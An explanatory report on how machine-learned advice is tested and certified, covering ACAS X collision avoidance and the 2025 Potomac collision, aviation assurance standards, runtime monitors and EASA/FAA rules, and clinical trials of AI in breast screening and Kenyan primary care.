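The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington accident, also describes ACAS Xa's algorithms as based on machine learning, although the computer does not learn the advice from recorded flights. The advice is optimal only for the model people specified, and real pilots may behave differently from those in the model.

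### How engineers tested ACAS X

Recorded flights play a large part in testing. Researchers picked out encounters between aircraft from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted a statistical model to these encounters, preserving relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Engineers can use such a model to generate as many new encounters as they need and simulate each one with and without the collision-avoidance system.

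The main result is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk. Engineers also measure the alert rate, because a system could get a low risk ratio by sending every crew an instruction. FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% compared with TCAS II, while reducing alerts by 65%. Fewer needless alerts might also improve compliance, but the simulations can't show whether they would.

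Flight trials check equipment and conditions that a simulation may represent poorly. United Airlines flew more than 2,000 hours with early commercial-quality TCAS II units, and Northwest flew about 2,500. Developers of collision-avoidance systems still rely on both simulation and flight trials, because flight trials can include only a few dangerous encounters.

Formal analysis uses mathematical proof to cover every case within stated limits, including those that simulations missed. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved which encounter geometries were safe for a given advisory if the aircraft moved as assumed. They compared their results with a development version of ACAS X and found cases in which its advice conflicted with the safe regions they had proved.

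ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table was large for aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's values in much less memory. The networks learned from the finished table, not from flights. This approximation created a new risk, because a network could match the table at every tested point and still give bad advice between those points.

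In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a way to check a prototype set of 45 such networks. Each network had 300 units that passed on their input if it was positive and produced zero otherwise. Checking every combination of active and inactive units separately was impossible, so their program split the problem into cases only where it had to. It proved several properties, for example that a network would never indicate all clear when an intruder was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs that violated other properties.

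Those proofs covered single pieces of advice, but safety depends on the whole sequence of advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore combined limits on the networks' outputs with limits on how aircraft could move, and traced every way an encounter could develop. They proved some simplified systems safe, but unsafe encounters could return when aircraft were allowed a wider range of movements. In 2025 Katz and colleagues still described compression by neural networks as a research topic. Certifying a model learned from data raises further problems.

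### No instruction to obey near Washington

The collision on 29 January 2025 happened at a height where TCAS II issues no avoidance instructions. American Airlines flight 5342 was circling to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport at night, while an Army helicopter followed a route that passed close to the approach path. The airliner was 448 feet above the ground when its crew received a traffic advisory. The aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots, which left about 18 seconds before they collided.

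The announcement was "Traffic, traffic", without a direction. The crew did not discuss it, and they did not detect the helicopter until about a second before impact. Pilots must not leave their assigned path because of a traffic advisory alone. TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, so the crew received no instruction to manoeuvre.

The controller's computer also gave a warning, 26 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but one of the pilots briefly pressed the transmit switch and blocked the key words. The instructor on board said they had an aircraft in sight. The NTSB concluded that the crew had never positively identified the airliner. The helicopter had no built-in collision-avoidance system. An app on the crew's tablets could have warned them 48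 seconds before impact, but their helmets could not receive its sound.

The height limit on resolution advisories was set because of the limitations of older equipment. Aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger advisories for aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would prevent many of these false alerts, but nobody adjusted the limit.

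In NTSB simulations, the newer ACAS Xa system would have given the airliner's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. With a lower height limit, it would also have issued a resolution advisory and reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. That reduction depends on the crew's response. It would be about 59% if the simulated crew always responded but only 65% of real crews did and the rest gained nothing.

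Lowering the limit could also cause harm, since a needless instruction is more disruptive when a crew is about to land. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study the change first and to require it only if it proved safe. It also recommended ACAS X for new airliners and for existing ones that must carry TCAS, and a helicopter version, ACAS Xr, for all helicopters in the busiest airspace. It recommended traffic displays that show which way other aircraft are heading as well. The NTSB (2026) testified about the investigation in February 2026. Better advice was only part of the remedy because, according to the agency's final report, the accident's probable cause included the helicopter route itself and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another.

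The FAA dealt with the route first. In March 2025 it removed the section beside the airport from its helicopter charts and barred the use of certain runways during specific helicopter operations. Changing the equipment takes much longer. Engineers completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* set November 2022 as the date for introducing ACAS X into the international rules. But Boeing and Airbus would not install a system without European approval, which took effect only in March 2025.

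The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS II designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely. When the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, no rule required airlines to switch from TCAS II, no ACAS Xa hardware was available for the type of airliner in the accident, and the standard for ACAS Xr was still a draft.

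## Certifying machine-learned advice for aircraft

Regulators took years to approve ACAS X, although people had written down every probability and penalty behind its advice. A neural network that advises pilots is harder to approve because it learns its behaviour from examples. The usual way to certify aircraft software is to trace each line of code to a written requirement, but a network has no lines of code that specify what it should do.

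### From failure class to line of code

Aircraft makers follow three linked standards. ARP4754B covers the development of whole systems, ARP4761A covers safety assessment, and DO-178C covers software. A failure's severity class limits how often the failure may happen. It also sets a development assurance level, which determines how much work the manufacturer must do to find design errors.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Assurance level |
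| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D |
| No safety effect | None | E |

The probability targets suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software fails because of design errors, which produce the same wrong result whenever the same inputs recur, and nobody can reliably quantify undiscovered errors. DO-178C therefore requires more evidence at higher levels, from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A, instead of setting a failure rate for software.

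Much of this evidence is a trace between requirements and code. Suppose a requirement says that a terrain warning must sound at least 30 seconds before impact. Engineers split it into smaller requirements, such as how often to compare the flight path with the map, then write code and tests for each. A reviewer can follow the trace from any line of code to its requirement, or from the requirement to the code. The engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. If the tests never reach a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement calls for.

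In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain where this method fails for learned models. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Developers can't split "find the runway in this picture" into smaller written requirements, so they supply labelled pictures instead. Training then sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Structural coverage also stops being useful, because every input passes through the whole network and one test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

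The software that runs the network can still satisfy DO-178C. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and engineers can trace and test it as usual. But even if the code has no errors, the network can mistake a motorway for a runway if its weights are wrong. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need to add.

### Learning assurance, step by step

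EASA's approach, called learning assurance, is planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. The agency has described it in a series of concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. Issue 02, published in March 2024, includes several trial applications of the method. In one, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked on visual landing guidance, in which a neural network finds the runway in camera images. If the system only advises the pilot, EASA classifies it as Level 1, or assistance. The following walk-through of the steps uses invented conditions and numbers.

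The developer first defines the operational domain, which for the landing system might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. The learned part needs its own, more detailed definition, called the operational design domain. This might include the height of the sun, the camera's angle and the amount of rain on the lens. As *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out, this definition also guides the choice of training data.

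The developer has to show that the data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the domain. Six sun positions, five runway surfaces, four bands of visibility and three seasons make 360 combinations, so collecting 100 approaches for each would take 36,000 in total. The developer also has to keep the training and test data independent. If pictures of the same runway appear in both, the network may do well in the test by recognising that runway, and then fail at an airport that was not in the training data.

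Training takes place on the ground, before the system enters service. The developer documents the data, settings and software behind each version of the model so that an investigator can reconstruct how a faulty version came about. If the developer wants to use the training process as evidence of safety, the training tools need formal qualification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers to rely on the finished model instead.

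Verification has two main parts, generalisation and robustness. Generalisation is how well the model performs on new inputs from its domain, and EASA wants a numerical limit on how much worse that performance could be than in the tests. Robustness is how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. For example, engineers could darken each picture by 10% and check that the predicted runway position barely moves. Both properties are hard to demonstrate for large networks. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project that looked for practical ways to demonstrate them.

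During implementation, engineers move the model from a powerful computer to a small one on the aircraft. They may have to store the weights with fewer digits, which can change the output in borderline cases. They must document the conversion and show that it has not made the model worse. Testing the hardware and software separately can't show this, so they must check the model again after combining the two.

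The last step is to monitor the system in operation. The system records data for safety checks and accident investigations, and the operator watches for drift. If airports adopted a new style of runway marking, for instance, the network might gradually find fewer runways. The developer could retrain it on the ground and release a new version through a controlled process, but the network is not allowed to learn during flight.

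Engineers draw these steps as a W. Ordinary aircraft development follows a V from system requirements down to parts and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for data, training and verification of the model. The W restores part of the lost traceability, since a reviewer can follow a requirement to the data chosen for it and to the test results. The reviewer still can't see how the network turns a particular picture into an answer.

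### How much testing can prove

If engineers can't read the logic, they might hope to test the model often enough to make up for it. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance of failure, *p*, and the outcome of one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, it is about:

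p = 3 / n

After 30,000 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial failed, they would need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. If they retrained the model to fix the problem, they would normally have to start counting again, because the retrained model would be a new model.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 30,000 in under 17 minutes, or about eight two-minute approaches. Successive pictures are almost identical, so if one is easy for the network, the next probably is too. In the worst case, the 30,000 pictures count as only eight trials, and the failure rate per approach could be as high as 31%.

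A failure rate that looks low per landing may still be too high per flight hour. The target for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 flight hours. If the average flight lasts two hours, with one landing, the system may fail in no more than 1 in 50,000 landings. Showing this would take 150,000 independent landings without a failure, which is a lot for a test programme but perhaps possible with recorded flights.

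The target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, so the same method would need 3 billion hours without a failure. The world's jet transports now fly about 75 million hours a year and would take 40 years to reach that total at the current rate. Simulators can run more encounters, but the resulting bound applies only to the conditions they simulate. If a simulator never includes low sun on a wet runway, even billions of runs can't show how often the system fails in that condition.

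Even for conventional software, nobody proves by testing that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours. Manufacturers rely on the development process to find design errors, but part of that process does not apply to learned models.

### Monitors that block bad advice

One way to fill the gap is to add a runtime monitor, a separate component that can block or replace the network's output while the system is running. One kind checks the input and withholds advice outside the operational design domain, for example when the picture is too dark. Another compares the output with a different source. For example, a landing system could hide its guidance if the runway position from the camera differs too much from the position given by satellite navigation and a database.

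The rate of dangerous advice is then:

rate of wrong outputs × share of wrong outputs that the monitor misses

If the network gives dangerously wrong guidance on 1 in 10,000 landings and the monitor misses 1% of those cases, dangerous guidance reaches the pilot on one landing in a million. The 1% must be measured on cases in which the network is wrong. Suppose low sun causes the network to make errors, and the monitor uses the same camera and misses 20% of the network's errors. Dangerous guidance then reaches the pilot on one landing in 50,000, which is 20 times as often. A monitor with different sensors and a different design is less likely to fail at the same time as the network.

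The 3/n limit also applies to testing the monitor. To show that it misses less than 1% of wrong outputs, engineers need about 300 wrong outputs, and it must catch them all. A good network makes so few errors that engineers would probably have to plant some, and real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. But a monitor can be a short set of fixed rules, which engineers can develop and trace in the conventional way to a high assurance level. The argument for a very low failure rate then depends mainly on how the monitor was developed and on its independence from the network.

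Monitors can also block correct guidance. If a monitor blocks 1% of it, pilots lose the guidance on about 100 of every 10,000 landings, in exchange for protection from a single dangerous error. That may be acceptable if pilots can easily land without the guidance. But a system that often goes blank is less useful, and its manufacturer may be tempted to make the monitor less strict.

EASA does not yet accept monitors as grounds for using machine learning in the most dangerous functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially reject applications with learned parts at assurance levels A or B. It also won't lower a learned part's assurance level just because the part belongs to a larger system.

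That cap depends on manufacturers classifying failures correctly. The MCAS and Air France 447 failures were both classified as major, which calls for level C. A learned system that relied on the same mistaken assumption about pilots could therefore be allowed under the cap.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publication Halldale, lists the subdivisions, and EASA has since described a Level 0 for analysis with no link to decisions.

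| Level | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1A | Gives a person information |
| 1B | Helps a person decide |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person, acting automatically under supervision |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person on shared tasks, under supervision |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it |
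| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

Decision support belongs in Level 1. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone website 120magl, gives an enhanced weather radar as an example of Level 1A and a suggested route as an example of Level 1B.

EASA considers the severity of a failure as well as the system's level when it decides how much evidence to require, because the levels don't measure danger. A learned collision-avoidance system that only told pilots to climb or descend would seem to fit Level 1B, although a wrong instruction could be catastrophic.

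EASA published its first proposal for formal AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and 120magl's summary lists several exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in use. Hazards fall into five classes, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact). A hazard's class and likelihood together determine the assurance level.

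The proposal also has human-factors requirements. The software must give the operator usable explanations of its output, and its design must help the operator and the software keep a common picture of the situation, divide tasks and deal with errors. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA added a test of whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and said regulators should also ask about alerts, overrides and training.

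These requirements address the operator's response, the weakest branch of an assurance case, but a manufacturer could satisfy some of them without improving that response. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps explaining a biased model's output did not clearly help clinicians resist it. A stronger test would put pilots in a simulator, give them mostly correct advice with some wrong advice mixed in, and count how often they followed the wrong advice. The guidance does cover one long-term risk, loss of skill, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists among the subjects of the ethics assessment.

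None of this is binding yet. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. The agency plans a second proposal to fit the general rules to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it was due in 2026, but Ryan's article still described it as a future step. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the rules, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

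In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can set special conditions for a particular project. EASA was already using its first two concept papers in this way when it published its 2023 roadmap.

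### The FAA starts with single projects

The FAA wants to learn from individual applications before it writes general guidance, whereas EASA is writing general rules before it approves many products. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but no detailed certification rules, and the agency does not seem to have issued binding general rules for learned models since.

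The roadmap tells manufacturers to use existing safety methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and to start with functions that can do little harm. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Only learned AI is eligible for early approval. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because designers must remain accountable for what the system does.

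An early test was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins described the network, its domain, its training data and its test results to the FAA. The two then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document it uses for questions that existing rules don't settle.

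The project was a sensible place to start because engineers can presumably run the original algorithm to get the right answer for as many test cases as they like, which isn't possible with photographs of runways. The function is also at level D, because it only makes recommendations and a pilot is always involved in the decision. That reasoning seems sound here, since a poor choice of cruising altitude usually just wastes fuel, and the crew needs clearance from a controller before changing altitude. It would be weaker for advice on avoiding terrain, where a pilot has less time to spot an error and the error matters more.

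FAA officials have also listed the properties they want manufacturers to measure in the finished model. For the cruise adviser, they would include:

- how closely its suggestions match the correct ones in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its domain
- how large its errors are likely to be in use, and how confident engineers can be in that estimate
- how much a small change in an input, such as wind or weight, alters the suggestion
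- whether the data cover all the inputs it could receive

Some in industry would go further and judge a learned function only by its behaviour. A source in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argued that pilots don't care whether a neural network or conventional software produces a result, as long as it works and alerts them if it fails. The 3/n bound limits how far testing alone can support this view. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing, so evidence from the finished product can support a level D adviser well. Level C takes 300,000 hours, and beyond that the evidence has to come increasingly from the development process and the surrounding system.

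### A common standard still in draft

A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard that both regulators could accept. The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was still unpublished in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A progress report, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave an earlier target of June. The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments.

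The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, and only up to level C. The committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B, which apply to more severe hazards, so manufacturers can't use this edition for systems at those levels. The committee plans to cover more kinds of learning in a second edition.

The committee has also left human factors out of the first edition. This is a large omission for decision support, because the standard will help a manufacturer show that a model is accurate but not that pilots respond well to its advice. The committee is preparing a separate report on human factors, which EUROCAE also lists as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

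Both regulators have reservations. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. It also wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to draw on a wide range of real projects. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the finished one. The draft does address testing by using performance thresholds to judge safety, but a well-documented process can still produce a poor model.

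### Approved systems and demonstrations

No learned cockpit adviser appears to have received full product approval by December 2026. Several have come part of the way.

| System | Advice to the pilot | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collins Recommended Cruise Level | An efficient altitude | FAA agreed on the evidence required |
| Daedalean traffic detection | Aircraft and birds seen by a camera | In certification, with no approval announced |
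| Daedalean visual landing guidance | The position of the runway | Cockpit testing |
| FOR-DEC AI | A comparison of options | Demonstration |
| Airbus and Mistral AI | Help with documents and flying tasks | Partnership signed in May 2026 |

The agreement on the cruise adviser is the firmest of these, but it settles only how Collins can show compliance and does not approve the product for use on an aircraft.

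Forecasts of the first approval have been too optimistic. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean's traffic detector, which is meant to help a single pilot in a small aircraft notice hazards, was on course for approval in early 2025. Daedalean describes an FAA issue paper and a similar European document from April 2022, and says the next step is to certify a specific application. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

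Another early candidate was software that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named this as a possible first use of AI, followed by traffic detection. EASA certified such a warning for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026, but this is not evidence that a machine-learned adviser has passed certification. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes a system that calculates landing performance from the aircraft's energy, and does not mention machine learning.

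FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is named after a checklist that pilots use to make decisions: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. It organises information for the crew, compares options and points out uncertainty. EASA chose it as one of 10 finalists from 50 entries in its "AI Olympics", where conference attendees voted for the medals. This shows professional interest in the software, but the vote was not a safety assessment. Kairós says that the crew can trace the software's reasoning and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. The experiments on automation bias give reason to test whether pilots check that reasoning, especially in an emergency.

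Language models could enter the cockpit by a similar route. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reports that Airbus sees documentation and pilot assistance as the first uses of its partnership with the French AI company. A model that helps an engineer search a manual has little direct effect on a flight, but one that answers a pilot's question about a failed hydraulic pump would be much harder to certify because free-text answers are hard to test exhaustively.

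### Objections from pilots and manufacturers

Pilots' associations accept AI as an aid but want people to keep full control. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the joint position of the European Cockpit Association and the international federation of pilots' associations, calls for systems that pilots can understand and training that preserves pilots' core skills. In Halldale's article, the European association warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations.

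The pilots' concern has some basis, because EASA's Level 2 does include automatic decisions and actions. The agency responds that a person supervises those actions, and that its first rules limit how critical the systems can be and forbid learning during operation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and none for 3B before 2050, which leaves time to settle the argument.

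Formal authority protects pilots less than the associations suggest, though. If a future Level 1 adviser gives instructions as urgent as those from TCAS II, keeping the pilot formally in charge will do little to stop the pilot from following a wrong one.

EASA and the European pilots' association disagree more deeply about opaque models. The association considers a system unsuitable for aircraft if people can't follow how it reaches its output, and wants AI to meet the same standards as other equipment. Taken literally, this would rule out most large neural networks, for which the DO-178C trace doesn't exist. EASA also wants explanations, but it expects extra safety measures where nobody can fully understand a model's logic. It would accept a different kind of evidence that gives equivalent assurance, while the pilots want the same kind that other equipment needs. Whether the assurance is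 equivalent will be clearer once some learned systems have a record in service.

The association also warns that a model at the edge of its domain may give no answer, or give an unfounded one without alerting the crew. EASA says its proposal covers behaviour outside the domain and requires organisations to set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations. Monitoring in service can reveal a pattern of bad advice, but only a check during the flight, by a runtime monitor or the crew, can stop the first instance. Pilots also object to manufacturers making money from the data pilots generate, and want it used only with their collective consent. Requiring consent could affect safety, because a developer with less flight data will find it harder to cover the whole operational domain.

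Manufacturers are more worried about doing the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European processes could raise costs so much that companies abandon learned systems, including ones that would improve safety. They want both regulators to accept the common standard, run joint pilot projects and recognise each other's findings. The FAA and EASA have promised to make full use of their existing safety agreement and to work together more closely on new technologies. Until they agree on what evidence a learned model needs, the engineers advise manufacturers to build it so that it can meet the stricter requirement on each point.

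## Testing clinical AI advice before and during use

A large hospital treats enough patients with sepsis to compare deaths with and without an alert, whereas serious aircraft accidents are too rare for this kind of comparison. But comparing deaths is slow and expensive, and many developers settle for cheaper evidence.

### Five levels of evidence

| Evidence | What researchers examine | What it leaves open |
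| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the model alone | Its answers on stored cases | Whether anyone would act on them |
| Reader study | Clinicians' decisions on test cases, with and without AI | How they would act with real patients |
| Silent trial | The model's output on live data, hidden from staff | How staff would respond |
| Randomised trial | Care with and without the software | Whether patients benefit, if it measures only decisions or delays |
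| Patient outcomes | Deaths, complications, recovery | Which part of the chain caused the result |

An accuracy test estimates only *e*, the chance that the advice is wrong. A reader study can also estimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, if the researchers report those cases separately. Most of the experiments on automation bias were reader studies. Each clinician often judges the same cases twice, weeks apart, once with AI and once without. The test set usually has a higher proportion of patients with disease than a normal clinic sees, and the answers don't affect any patient's care.

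In a silent trial, the AI runs on live patient data but its advice is hidden, as the TCAS display was on Piedmont's 1982 flights. The trial can expose faults that tests on stored records miss. For example, a stored record might include a blood result that actually reached the computer an hour after the alert should have sounded. A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to the advice, because nobody sees it.

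Randomised trials include the clinician's response. Researchers often assign clinicians to the software instead of individual patients, since a doctor who learns something from the advice can't forget it for the next patient. The price is a loss of statistical information, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. The number of patients has to be divided by:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

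Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ICC is the share of variation in results due to differences between clinicians. With 91 patients per clinician and a hypothetical ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, so 9,300 patients provide about as much information as 4,900 independent ones.

Trials of clinical AI normally have no group in which the software decides alone, so even a large trial with good patient outcomes can't show whether the clinician's review makes the advice safer. Researchers can include such a group when the task is reading stored images, but it is hard to justify when the task is treating patients.

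### The engineering record

A trial tests one version of a product under the conditions of that trial. Developers also need a record of how they looked for faults that the trial might never trigger.

IEC 62304 is the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, from planning and requirements through testing, maintenance and handling reported problems. It has three safety classes: A if a failure can't cause injury, B if it could cause minor injury, and C if it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more documentation, much like the assurance levels in aviation. Since a 2015 amendment, developers can take account of safeguards outside the software, including clinical procedures, when they choose the class. A developer who assumes that doctors will catch errors may therefore choose a lower class, just as Boeing gave MCAS a less severe hazard classification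 because it assumed pilots would counter the system's errors.

Like DO-178C, the standard is hard to apply to learned models, especially those from another company. The standard calls such a component "software of unknown provenance". The developer must specify what the component has to do and check any published list of its known faults, but may never see how the supplier built it.

IEC 62366-1 covers usability. The developer lists the mistakes users could make, tests early designs, and then has representative users try the finished product in situations where a mistake could cause harm. FDA guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If 5% of nurses would misread a screen, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 in a test would do so. Such tests are good for finding confusing displays but not for measuring how often people make mistakes. They reveal automation bias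 only if the developer includes wrong advice in the test situations.

England also requires a clinical safety case. The standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use them. Both require a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The hazard log is based on the same kind of risk analysis as ISO 14971.

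There are two standards because neither the developer nor the hospital controls every hazard. Suppose a laboratory renames a blood test and the sepsis alert can no longer find the result. The developer can make the software display "score unavailable" instead of showing nothing, but only the hospital can make sure that the laboratory announces the change and that someone tests the alert afterwards. The QRISK2 error arose in a similar way, where one company's formula connected to another's record system. If either log lists "clinical judgement" as the safeguard against a wrong recommendation, the safety officer should ask for evidence that clinicians do reject such recommendations.

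### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is one of the largest randomised tests of AI advice in medicine. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination, marked suspicious areas, and sent the examination to one or two radiologists depending on the score. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported what happened afterwards.

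| | With AI | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer (by subtraction) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and hardly any extra false alarms. But finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms. So the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

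The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if its interval-cancer rate was less than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones, but the researchers presented these counts only as descriptive results.

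The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same underlying risk, so apart from chance, the remaining 65 or so must be cancers that would have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and don't always progress. About half of the increase in these was in the high-grade type, which is more likely to become dangerous. Longer follow-up is needed to show how many women benefited.

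The triage matters more than the extra cancers detected when judging whether the human check is safe. Only one radiologist read each examination with a low score, so human scrutiny was lowest where the software rated the risk lowest. The interval-cancer result is good evidence that this did not greatly increase missed cancers. It doesn't show how radiologists responded to the software's incorrect marks, and the trial had no group in which the AI read alone.

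### A language-model adviser in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's advice tool, AI Consult, sends the record to the language model GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. The tool then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then leave the decision unchanged.

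*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the AI tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
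| --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the relative reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%.

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. During that month, clinicians often ignored red alerts or got them too late because the system was slow. Penda cut the system's average response time to under three seconds, coached staff, and told each clinician how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool,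 which Penda could measure because AI Consult ran during their visits without showing them its alerts. The model was the same throughout, so an accuracy test could not have predicted this change.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% among those who saw the alerts, but did not fall among those who didn't. A green tick was weak reassurance, though, because the doctors found treatment errors in 34% of the visits whose last treatment rating was green. A clinician who became less careful after seeing one would have made omission errors.

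The study's main weakness is that the doctors judged care from notes, without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The doctors also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

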